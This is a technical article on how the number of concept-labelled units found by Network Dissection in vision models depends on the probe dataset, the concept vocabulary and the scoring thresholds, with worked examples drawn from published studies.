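# How the Number of Concept-Labelled Units in a Vision Model Depends on the Probe Dataset and the Scoring Choices

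## What is counted when a unit is given a concept label

Researchers who study image-recognition networks often try to label each internal unit with what it responds to, such as lamps or grass. Since 2017 they have had a standard way to do this for many units at once. They run the network on a large set of labelled images, compare where each unit responds with where each labelled thing appears, and count the units in a layer that match a label well enough. Papers use these counts to compare how interpretable networks are, meaning how well a person can make sense of their parts. The count depends on the images, the list of labels and several numerical settings that the analyst chooses, as well as on the network.

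### Units, activation maps and probe datasets

Most of the networks in question are convolutional. They pass an image through a stack of layers, each containing many filters. Each filter slides across the output of the previous layer and produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. High numbers mark the places where the image resembles the pattern that the filter acquired in training. A unit is one filter together with its map, also called a channel of the layer. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used as the test case for much of this work, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, and each produces a map of 13 by 13 cells for every image. Each cell therefore depends on a sizeable patch of the image, known as its receptive field.

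Training adjusts a network towards correct outputs without assigning a meaning to any unit. To discover that a unit responds to lamps, an analyst has to run the trained model on images in which lamps are labelled. A set of labelled images used this way is called a probe dataset. Its images are usually not the ones the model was trained on, and its labels need not be the ones the model was trained to predict.

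*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure how well single units align with single human concepts. Earlier work had relied on people to look at the image patches that excite a unit most and write down what they saw. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in the extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that this does not scale to ever larger networks. The target was a disentangled representation, in which separate variables line up with separate factors in the world, such as one unit for lamps and another for beds. In the extreme case, every unit would match exactly one concept. Bau and colleagues did not expect real networks to reach that, and used the alignment scores to measure how close they come. Two layers can support classification equally well and still differ in how many of their units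 match a concept. The method also misses concepts that several units encode jointly, a limit that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Broden

The measurement needs images with many kinds of label. No single dataset had them, so Bau and colleagues merged five (ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset) into Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". *In Review of Network Dissection* (Dos Santos Ferreira, 2025) gives its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts.

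Every concept in Broden corresponds to an English word. Broden merges synonyms, except for 29 that are overly general (such as "machine" for "car"), drops distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and keeps only labels with at least ten sample images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

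| Category | Concepts | Source | Label covers | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the image | pixels | 59,250 |

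The six categories add up to 1,376, not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. Objects, parts, materials and colours have 861 entries in total, but Fong and Vedaldi (2018) count 682 concepts with pixel masks in *Net2Vec*, which reuses Broden. The difference of 179 is the same as that between 1,376 and 1,197. For scoring, the code that Bau and colleagues released gives each word one primary category, the one in which it has the greatest coverage.

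The share of images or pixels that contain a concept is its base rate, and in Broden base rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. On average, a colour name occurs in about 94 per cent of Broden's images and a scene in 0.06 per cent. Colours are easy to label because a program gives each pixel the most probable of eleven colour names. Those eleven names are under one per cent of the vocabulary but account for more than half of all pairings of an image with a label.

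### From activations to a score

The analyst first runs every Broden image through the network, without further training, and stores the activation maps. $A_k(x)$ denotes the map of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $a_k$ denotes a single value in such a map.

Next comes a cut-off that turns degrees of response into "on" and "off". For each unit, Bau and colleagues take its activations over every cell of every map in the dataset and find the level $T_k$ that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed:

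$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own $T_k$, so all units are on equally often, and a unit with generally large activations gains no advantage. With maps of 13 by 13 cells, Broden provides about 10.7 million cells per unit, of which about 53,500 are on, an average of less than one per image. The fraction 0.005, usually written τ, is a choice, and larger values make units more likely to receive general labels such as colours.

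The labels have a much finer resolution than the maps, so the analyst enlarges each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values as weighted averages of neighbouring original values. The analyst anchors each original value at the centre of its receptive field. The enlarged map $S_k(x)$ then gives a binary mask $M_k(x)$, which is 1 where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$ and 0 elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues warn that a mask may be misplaced by a few pixels, because units do not always respond to the centre of their receptive field.

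The method then scores the mask as if it were a rough attempt to outline an object. Let $L_c(x)$ be the set of pixels in image $x$ that carry the label $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the mask and the concept overlap divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

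The score is 0 if the unit's region and the concept's region never share a pixel, and 1 if they coincide everywhere. Both sums cover the whole dataset and come before the division, so each unit-concept pair gets a single score.

The sums include only the Broden images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. When $c$ is an object, this excludes the photographs from the texture collection, which have no object labels. Including them would lower the score of a unit that correctly responded to a lamp in one of them, because the lamp would not be labelled. The threshold $T_k$, however, comes from all the images, so within the subset a unit may be on for rather more or less than 0.5 per cent of the area.

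The same problem occurs within qualifying images, where pixels without any object label still count as pixels without a lamp. A comment in the code shows that Bau and colleagues considered leaving such pixels out but decided that this "does not work that well".

### A worked example

Suppose a unit is scored on three images of 100 pixels each. Image A is a bedroom with a lamp, image B is a beach with labelled objects but no lamp, and image C is a close-up of woven cloth from the texture collection. The unit is on in 10 pixels of A, 6 of B and 10 of C. At the real threshold it would be on in only one or two of the 300 pixels, but larger numbers are easier to follow. The candidate labels are the object "lamp" and the colour "brown".

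| Image | Unit on | Lamp | Unit and lamp | Unit or lamp | Brown | Unit and brown | Unit or brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| C | 10 | no object labels | left out | left out | 30 | 6 | 34 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 30 | | 14 | 112 |

The IoU for "lamp" is 6/30 = 0.20. For "brown" it is 14/112 = 0.125, counted over all three images because every image has colour labels. The unit gets the label "lamp", which has the higher IoU.

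The lamp score depends on which images enter the sum, even when the unit and its activations stay the same. If image C counted for objects too, the union would grow by 10 pixels and the score would drop to 6/40 = 0.15. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, which leaves only image A and gives 6/24 = 0.25.

### Passing units and different concepts

A layer of 256 units and a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts yield 306,432 scores. Bau and colleagues keep only the best-matching concept for each unit, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. They drop the unit's other concepts, even those that also exceed 0.04. This threshold looks low and needs separate justification.

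Researchers can then count either the units that pass or the different concepts among their labels. The second total is known in the literature as the number of unique detectors. If 30 units pass, and 12 are labelled "dog" while the other 18 each have a label no other unit has, the layer has 30 detectors and 19 unique detectors.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the second figure as their measure of interpretability because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. They note that it may favour large networks. A network with more units has more chances to match a new concept. They also report the figure divided by the number of units, but this does not fully correct the problem. The vocabulary is finite, so in a wide enough layer the ratio must fall however well the units match their concepts.

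The scripts in the code from Bau and colleagues compute different totals, so anyone who reruns the method should check which one a script uses. The script that draws the bar chart for a layer uses each unit's single best label. A sample script for comparing networks counts a unit in every category where its best score passes the threshold. That script's overall figure for unique detectors counts passing units rather than distinct concepts, so twelve dog units add twelve to the total.

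### What the count was for

On their project page, Bau and colleagues list three questions behind the work: how to detect and quantify a disentangled representation, whether interpretable units reflect something special about how a network arranges its features or are "a chimera", and which training conditions produce more or less entanglement. They use the IoU and the count of unique detectors to answer the first. For the second, they applied a random rotation to a layer's units and counted again. Most of the comparisons address the third. They set early layers against late ones, AlexNet against deeper architectures, training on objects against training on scenes, and training with human labels against self-supervised tasks such as colouring grey photographs or solving picture puzzles.

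All of these keep the images and settings fixed and vary the network. This sensibly protects a ranking against any bias that affects every network alike, but not against a probe dataset that suits one network better than another. Broden takes all its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, from ADE, a collection made for analysing scenes. Its vocabulary might therefore cover more of the concepts learned by a network trained to recognise scenes than of those learned by a network trained to recognise isolated objects.

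Researchers have since modified the method and applied it to newer types of network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human labels with the output of a second network that labels pixels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses the original method with Broden. Its experiments include a vision transformer, which has no convolutional maps, so the model's outputs had to be placed back on the matching patches of the image before scoring.

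### The choices in order

An analyst who repeats the procedure has to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. Which images to use as the probe dataset. According to Fong and Vedaldi, any dataset with labels for pixels or whole images will serve.
2. Which concepts to put on the list, and how fine to make the labels, both in meaning (chair or chair leg) and in space (whole image or pixel).
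3. Whether to check that a simple classifier can learn each concept from a network's features at all. Network Dissection has no such step.
4. Where to set the activation threshold, and whether to apply it before or after enlarging the map. Fong and Vedaldi apply it before.
5. Which similarity score to compute, and over which images.
6. Whether to choose a match and grade it on the same images. Bau and colleagues do. Fong and Vedaldi, who look for the best unit for each concept, choose it on one part of Broden and report its score on another.
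7. Where to put the pass mark, and with what baseline to compare the resulting count.
8. Whether to report passing units, different concepts or a ratio.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged the first two, writing that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set." A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for will score badly, however cleanly it responds. If a layer has 40 unique detectors, its units matched 40 of Broden's 1,197 labels on about 63,000 images, under the settings above. Different images or labels could change that count without any change to the network, so it is unclear how much of the count reflects the network and how much reflects the labelled dataset.

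## Choosing the probe images

The most direct way to test how much the probe images matter is to change them while keeping the network and method fixed. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a ResNet18, a common convolutional classifier. It was trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They ran Network Dissection on it once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k (called ADE in Broden) and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

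### One network, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues dissected the last layer before the classifier, which has 512 units, and compared the 123 units that passed the 0.04 threshold on both datasets. The main text of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* says that 60 of these units had very different labels, but the supplement says 69 and lists them all. The preprint contains the same two figures. Their conference slides give 56 per cent, which matches 69 of 123 (60 would be 49 per cent), so 69 is the better-supported number.

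The line between "very different" and "similar" is a matter of judgement. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but "car" and "bus" as very different. Only 24 of the 123 units receive exactly the same word on both datasets. Another 30 receive words that the researchers judged similar, such as "sea" and "water".

The supplement also gives each unit's score for both of its labels on both datasets. The rows below are a selection from the 69.

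| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal | Label from Pascal | IoU on Pascal | IoU on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.279 | 0.000 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 | bicycle | 0.201 | 0.018 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| 248 | bed | 0.127 | 0.027 | TV monitor | 0.063 | 0.000 |
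| 337 | water | 0.072 | 0.053 | boat | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.079 | 0.064 |

Some of these labels only just pass, such as "tent" for unit 257, which a slightly higher pass mark would remove. Others score well above the pass mark on both datasets. Unit 446's score for "pool table" is one of the highest in the ADE20k run, but its score for the same concept on Pascal is 0.006.

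The number of unique detectors changes too. The same 123 units have 57 different labels on ADE20k and 45 on Pascal. The totals for the whole layer could be further apart or closer together, because these 123 exclude units that passed on only one dataset. What the network appears to have learned changes more than the total. It has eleven bus units and no pool table units when probed with Pascal, but two bus units and seven pool table units with ADE20k.

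### Whether polysemantic units explain the difference

Both labels for a unit like 239 could be correct if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, in this case horses and pool tables. Each dataset would then reveal only one of the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with the cross-scores in the table. They reasoned that a polysemantic unit should pass for both concepts, found that only 7 of the 69 units did so on either dataset, and concluded that polysemantic units were not the cause of the differing labels.

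The labels' names are one reason the test is weaker than it looks. On ADE20k, 40 of the 69 units score 0.0 for their Pascal label. Four labels ("bus", "TV monitor", "airplane" and "train") account for 25 of these zeros, and they score 0.0 for every unit in the list that has them. ADE20k probably has no label called "bus", since it is unlikely that none of the units overlapped with any bus, and other units in the same run received the labels "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". Bau and colleagues merged such synonyms when they built Broden, but this comparison evidently used unmerged names. For the affected units, the test could not have found a second passing concept on ADE20k, so the count of 7 is a minimum.

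Different names do not explain every difference between the datasets, however. Unit 257 scored 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal, but its best label on ADE20k was "tent", at 0.042. The ADE20k vocabulary includes "autobus", which was assigned to units 345 and 386, so "autobus" cannot have scored above 0.042 for unit 257. Even if "bus" and "autobus" were treated as the same label, the unit's score for buses would be at least 85 per cent lower on ADE20k. For unit 239, "horse", which is in both vocabularies, scores 0.171 on one dataset and 0.011 on the other.

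The same kind of limit is much less informative for some other units. Unit 309 has "washer" at 0.109 on ADE20k and "bus" at 0.065 on Pascal. "Autobus" could also have scored 0.065 on ADE20k, second to "washer", without changing the published numbers.

Passing for both concepts is also poor evidence that a unit is polysemantic. The seven pairs are water and bird, table and wine glass, signboard and body, flower and food, waterfall and mountain, water and boat, and bed and curtain. Most of these pairs often appear together in photographs. A unit that responds to boats would pass for both boat and water if its activation extended into the surrounding water.

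A bigger problem is that both concepts have to pass on the same dataset. If unit 239 responds to both horses and pool tables, it could still pass for "horse" only where horses are common enough and for "pool table" only where pool tables are, which is the pattern in the table. The cross-scores therefore do not distinguish a polysemantic unit from one whose label is an accident of the images. An analyst could distinguish the two cases by applying the threshold from the Pascal run to ADE20k and checking whether the unit's activation exceeds it on pool tables.

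### How the images change the label

One cause is the activation threshold $T_k$, which the analyst recomputes for each dataset so that 0.5 per cent of the cells exceed it. When a dataset has few buses, a unit that responds mainly to buses gets a lower threshold, and it then counts as "on" for whatever activates it most strongly after buses. Its mask on ADE20k may therefore consist largely of responses that would have counted as "off" on Pascal. This is probably why a unit that fits "bus" so well on Pascal has "tent" as its best label on ADE20k.

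Base rates also limit the score directly. Let $p$ be the share of the pixels that a concept covers, and τ the share in which the unit is on. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of the two, and the union no smaller than the larger, so approximately

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} \leq \frac{\min(\tau, p)}{\max(\tau, p)}$$

With τ = 0.005, even the best possible unit can exceed 0.04 only for concepts that cover between 0.02 and 12.5 per cent of the pixels. This may be one reason why none of the 123 units is labelled "wall" or "sky".

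Dogs show how much this can matter. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, they appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Suppose that a dog fills a tenth of each image it appears in. Dogs then cover 1.2 per cent of Pascal's pixels and 0.05 per cent of ADE20k's. The highest possible score for a dog unit is 0.005/0.012 = 0.42 on Pascal and 0.0005/0.005 = 0.10 on ADE20k. A less perfect unit that covers a third of the dog pixels in each dataset would score as follows:

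| | Pascal | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels with unit on | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of pixels with dog | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Overlap | 0.4% | 0.017% |
| Union | 1.3% | 0.533% |
| IoU | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The unit detects the same fraction of the dogs in both datasets, but it would count as a clear dog detector on Pascal but not on ADE20k. An analyst who used only ADE20k might give it another label or count it as uninterpretable.

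Rarity alone cannot explain why the two bus units change order, though. A low base rate lowers the maximum score for all units alike, so it should not change their ranking. Unit 257 matches buses better than unit 386 on Pascal, by 0.279 to 0.200, but on ADE20k unit 386 scores 0.067 for "autobus" and unit 257 scores at most 0.042. Either something else in the ADE20k images activates unit 257 more than unit 386, or the buses there look different in a way that affects only one of the units.

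Finally, the datasets differ in the context in which a scene appears. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at random images of the same scene from Pascal and ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal sleeping on a bed, with little of the room in view, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms. Pascal's tree farm images include people, unlike ADE20k's.

This may be why most of the network's bed units lose their label on Pascal. Six of the 123 units are labelled "bed" on ADE20k, and only unit 43 keeps that label. One becomes "bedclothes", which is close. The other four become "TV monitor" (twice), "curtain" and "airplane", with scores for "bed" between 0.008 and 0.027. Pascal's vocabulary includes "bed", so a missing label doesn't explain the changes. A unit that responds to a made bed in a furnished room may respond only weakly to a close-up of a cat sleeping on one, and the cat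 also covers pixels that would otherwise count as bed.

### Similar results with other methods

The effect extends beyond single units. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared concept activation vectors. An analyst obtains one by training a linear classifier on a layer's outputs to separate images with a concept from images without it. The vector is the direction, across all the layer's units, in which the classifier's evidence for the concept increases. A test called TCAV uses the vector to estimate whether the concept influences the network's predictions. If a network represented "chair" by a single direction, vectors from ADE20k and Pascal should point roughly the same way.

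The two vectors for each concept are barely aligned. Across 32 concepts that each appear in at least 1 per cent of the images, their mean cosine similarity is 0.078 in the main text but 0.087 in the accompanying table, which agrees with the 32 individual values in the supplement. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors are only slightly more alike than chance. The highest value was 0.267, for "ceiling". The classifiers still worked well, with a mean AUC of 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

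Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in the datasets' distributions, such as different base rates. Base rates fit the result for "dog" better than the result for "chair", their other example. Chairs appear in similar shares of the two datasets' images (16.7 per cent in ADE20k and 13.5 per cent in Pascal), yet the chair vectors have a cosine of just 0.034. Context seems a likelier cause for "chair", because, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out, a classifier of this kind can score well by learning features that merely accompany the concept. Chairs may appear with desks in one dataset and with people in the other.

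Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the examples of a concept fixed and redrew only the random contrast images. The vectors still changed, and their variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random images. A fair baseline for the figure of 0.08 would be the cosine between vectors from two halves of ADE20k, which Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report. Nearly all of the disagreement would come from the change of dataset if that cosine were 0.9, but most of it would be noise if the cosine were 0.2.

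Experiments with synthetic images avoid some of these doubts. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated images of patterned, coloured shapes and trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They then made two concept vectors for "striped" from the same network, changing only whether the stripes were on the left or the right of the probe images. With the left-hand vector, stripes appeared to have a strong positive influence on the class, but with the right-hand vector, the result was often no different from chance.

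The images without the concept also matter. In a skin-cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for medical concepts were 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the contrast was a set of random images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when it was a set of images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. They conclude that the choice of contrast can substantially change what a vector means. Images without the concept also affect Network Dissection, because a unit's activations on them count towards the union in its score.

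*CoProNN* (2024) reports the same sensitivity for three concept-based explanation methods, including TCAV. The test used Broden's texture images to explain how a network classifies animals. Only the "striped" images resembled the animals, because they included tiger and fish stripes. The "dotted" and "chequered" images showed clothing, materials or computer drawings.

Language models show the effect too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, a language model from Google. For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Any one of these sets alone would have seemed to show clearly what the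 unit responds to. Across four collections of text, the annotated units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. They examined only the top ten sentences at a time, a narrower sample than Network Dissection's top 0.5 per cent. To guard against the same illusion, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of an image classifier, looks beyond the top examples and samples images from ten evenly spaced ranges of activation.

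### Matching the probe to the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset whose distribution resembles that of the training data, and they offer a way to check the resemblance. The analyst runs the network on the probe images and records its predictions, then replaces the final layer with a new one trained on the probe images alone to reproduce those predictions. The earlier layers stay unchanged. If the probe images cover the same range of content as the training images, the new layer should behave almost the same as the old one.

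For the scene network, the new layer agreed with the original on 63.7 per cent of predictions with Pascal and 75.7 per cent with ADE20k. For a different network, whose training and probe images came from the same collection of bird photographs, agreement was 89.3 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these figures upper bounds on how much of a model an explanation can capture. They argue that labelled concepts carry less information than the network's full features, so an explanation built from concepts should not do better on the same images.

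The figures are better read as estimates than as hard limits. A new layer trained on few images may do badly because it has too many weights to fit, and an explanation with fewer weights might be less affected. Dataset size could also explain part of the gap between Pascal and ADE20k. Across the 365 scene classes, Pascal has an average of about 28 images per class and ADE20k about 54, before any are set aside for testing. Cutting ADE20k down to Pascal's size would make the comparison fairer. The test also measures predictions rather than unit labels, so 75.7 per cent does not mean that three-quarters of the labels are right.

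Units whose correct label is known provide better evidence that matching helps. In the final layer of a classifier, each unit stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a labelling method that replaces human annotations with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a phrase. The phrases no longer depend on the dataset, so the images can change while the vocabulary stays fixed. The test network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of mostly single objects, and the vocabulary was the class names.

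| Probe images | Final-layer units with the correct label |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training images | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

This removes the problem of "bus" and "autobus", but the choice of images still makes a difference of almost 50 percentage points. CIFAR-100 consists of tiny pictures in 100 classes, so the difference reflects image quality as well as subject. Final-layer units are also easier to label with matched images, because each unit was trained on a class that the ImageNet images are certain to contain. Units in the middle of a network may respond to concepts that those images don't contain.

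Matching the probe images to the training images mainly helps with thresholds and base rates. A unit's top 0.5 per cent of activations then come from the kind of thing that activated it most strongly in training, so the analyst is less likely to label it by its second-strongest response. The concepts common in the probe images will also tend to be the ones the network had the most opportunity to learn.

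A matched probe cannot separate things that always occurred together in training. If every bed in the training images stood in a furnished bedroom, the beds in a matched probe would too. A unit that responded to bedroom furniture in general could then be labelled "bed", however many matched images the analyst added. Pascal's close-ups of sleeping animals are useful because they do not match the training images. When a unit loses the label "bed" on them, the analyst learns that the unit needs more than a bed to respond. For a network that will be used on unfamiliar images, this may be more important to know than what a matched probe shows. The last row of the table above suggests that an analyst can use both kinds of image, since adding Broden to the ImageNet images did not reduce accuracy.

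Matching the probe dataset to the training data also conflicts with one of the main uses of the count, comparing networks trained on scenes with networks trained on objects. No single probe dataset can match both kinds of training data. If each network had its own matched probe, the counts would come from different images and vocabularies, so they would not be comparable. An analyst could instead run both networks on a scene-centred probe and on an object-centred one, and trust the ranking only if it is the same on both.

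Researchers often have little choice of probe images, because few large datasets have concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their advice hard to follow, and they give the same reason for testing Network Dissection on just one network. With only one network tested, it is unclear whether 69 of 123 is typical. A network trained on objects might keep more of its labels on Pascal, which has many animals and vehicles, and lose more on ADE20k.

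The two datasets also differ in size, subject, base rates, context and label names, so we cannot tell how many of the 69 changes each difference caused. Some units would probably change label even between two random halves of ADE20k, especially those close to the pass mark. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* measures this kind of variation by resampling a single dataset. A cleaner experiment would merge the synonyms, cut both datasets to the same number of images, and subtract the number of changes that occur between two halves of the same dataset.

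## Choosing the concept list and the grain of the labels

After choosing the images, the analyst needs a list of concepts, and a unit can only receive a label from this list. If no concept on the list fits, the unit is either left out of the count or given the closest available label. Zhou and colleagues describe two reasons a unit can be left out with Broden. It may respond to something that has no label, perhaps because it is hard to name, such as "the corner of a room". Or it may respond to something more specific than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and score too low on "chair" to count as a detector.

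### Labels that are too broad

Suppose that legs make up 10 per cent of all chair pixels. A unit that responds to every chair-leg pixel and nothing else has an IoU of 0.10 for "chair", because it covers a tenth of the chair area and the union is the whole chair area. A unit that responds to only 30 per cent of the leg pixels, and nothing else, scores 0.03 and does not count. If "chair leg" were on the concept list, the same unit would score 0.30 for that label.

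| Leg pixels found | IoU for "chair" | IoU for "chair leg" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The activation threshold complicates this, because every unit has to be on in 0.5 per cent of the cells. If chairs cover 2 per cent of the pixels, and legs therefore 0.2 per cent, even a unit that covers all the leg pixels must also be on elsewhere. Its score for "chair leg" is then at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.40, and the score of the unit that covers 30 per cent of the leg pixels drops to 0.09. Both scores still pass. But a label for the legs of wooden stools, which cover perhaps 0.01 per cent of the pixels, would be useless, because no unit could score more than 0.02 for it.

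In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that every house also counts as a building. Unit 196 in a late layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes scored 0.098 for "house" but only 0.031 for "building". If the list had included only the broader word, the unit would have scored too low to receive a label. The unit was also active in 63 per cent of bandstand pixels and 57 per cent of pavilion pixels, so it may respond to small roofed structures in general rather than houses specifically.

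An analyst can often spot a label that is too broad by checking what share of the unit's active region lies inside the labelled region. For the chair-leg unit in the first example, the share is 100 per cent even when the IoU is 0.03. A unit that has little to do with chairs would be active mostly outside them.

Broad labels can also pass, but they hide differences between units. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the most common label in one layer of a ResNet50 is "dog", which covers more than 146 of the 2,048 units. Together, these units would add one to the number of unique detectors. Some may well be duplicates, but others could respond to particular breeds, muzzles or coats, and a list with no label narrower than "dog" cannot separate them.

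*Discover-then-Name* (2024) shows how changing the list affects such cases. It names features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Two features were both named "tree". Adding "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list gave each feature a more exact name. Removing "tree" instead changed the names to "ornaments" and "branches", which fit worse. Either change turns one distinct label into two, so a higher count of distinct concepts does not by itself mean better labels.

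### Labels that are missing

A unit can receive a misleading label when the concept list lacks a suitable one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found that unit 1 of a scene network seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20k has neither label, and the best match was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. The match is understandable because shop fronts often carry brand names, but it would mislead anyone who hadn't seen the images. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the score rose.

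They also used ADE20k to probe a network trained to recognise bird species, although few of its labels suit that task. The best matches included "pool table", at 0.328, and "car", at 0.22. These scores come from a variant of the method that divides activations into five ranges and allows combinations of up to three concepts, so the usual threshold of 0.04 does not apply exactly. The choice of images also partly explains the poor matches. Still, a high score does not prove that the right concept was on the list.

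For the same bird network, La Rosa and Gilpin compared a general list of everyday things with one that included species, colours and body parts. They asked 100 people to rate the resulting labels from 1 to 5. The general list did better on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32) but much worse on whether they were relevant to the task (2.59 against 4.30). Its labels were often "bird" or "animal", which are correct for almost any unit in such a network and so give very little information about a particular one. The two lists scored nearly the same on whether the level of detail was right (3.22 against 3.27). La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that non-experts find it hard to mark down a label like "bird".

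### Labels that are too narrow

The opposite mismatch occurs when a unit responds to a broad category and the list includes only its members. A unit for all four-legged animals can only be labelled "dog", "horse" or "cow", and its responses to the other animals lower its score. Massidda and Bacciu built masks for broader WordNet terms by combining the masks of narrower ones. By their count, this increased Broden's object labels from 672 to 1,177. More than half of the concepts that then matched a unit in AlexNet by IoU were among those added.

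This figure probably overstates the gain, because they counted every passing concept for each unit, whereas Network Dissection keeps only the best one. In their example taxonomy, "cat" is the only animal under "feline", so the two labels have the same mask and the same score, and a single cat unit adds both to the total.

A dictionary may also group concepts differently from the network. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) calls the choice of admissible concepts an "ontological commitment" and points out that dogs and cats can be grouped together as pets or separated by zoology. It reproduces a hierarchy extracted from a ResNet10 that places the dugong, a marine mammal, near the snorkel and the jellyfish, apparently because their typical backgrounds look alike. WordNet places the dugong with the elephant and the gazelle. No broader term from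 WordNet would suit a unit that responds to things photographed under water.

### Broden's merging rules

Bau and colleagues merged Broden's synonyms using hand-written lists in their code. One list gives preferred names, such as "bush" for "shrub" and "road" for "route". Another blocks the 29 synonyms that were too general. For instance, joining the sources had made "wheel" an alias of "bicycle", which could have put bicycles and wheels under one label.

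The choice of concepts and the grain of their labels affect the count. MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, lists unit 291 as "bicycle" and unit 103 as "wheel". If the concept list had merged the two words, these units would have shared a label.

Merging labels also changes the scores. Suppose buses cover 0.2 per cent of the pixels, a unit is active on 0.5 per cent, and the two overlap on 0.04 per cent. The IoU is 0.04/0.66 = 0.061. Now suppose half of the buses are labelled "autobus" instead, as can happen when an analyst combines ADE20k and Pascal without merging names. The overlap with each label falls to 0.02 per cent and the IoU to 0.02/0.58 = 0.034, so the unit no longer passes the threshold. An even split makes little difference for a concept that covers far more pixels than the unit, because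 the union nearly halves along with the overlap.

Dropping "left" and "right" puts all arms under one label. A unit that responded only to left arms could then score at most about 0.5. The same limit would apply to a unit that responds to both arms if the labels were kept separate. Merging them is probably better for most image classifiers, since their training often includes mirrored copies of the images.

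Broden also labels body parts without naming their owner, so the legs of people and cats share the label "leg". If chair legs have that label too and make up a tenth of all leg pixels, the chair-leg unit again cannot score above 0.10, this time because the label also covers other legs.

Broden's minimum of ten images per label excludes the rarest concepts, but many of the 1,197 that remain may still be too rare to be matched and counted. ADE20k and Pascal together have about 30,000 images with object labels. An object that fills a tenth of each image it appears in would have to appear in about 60 images to cover the 0.02 per cent of pixels that a match requires.

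### Near-synonyms

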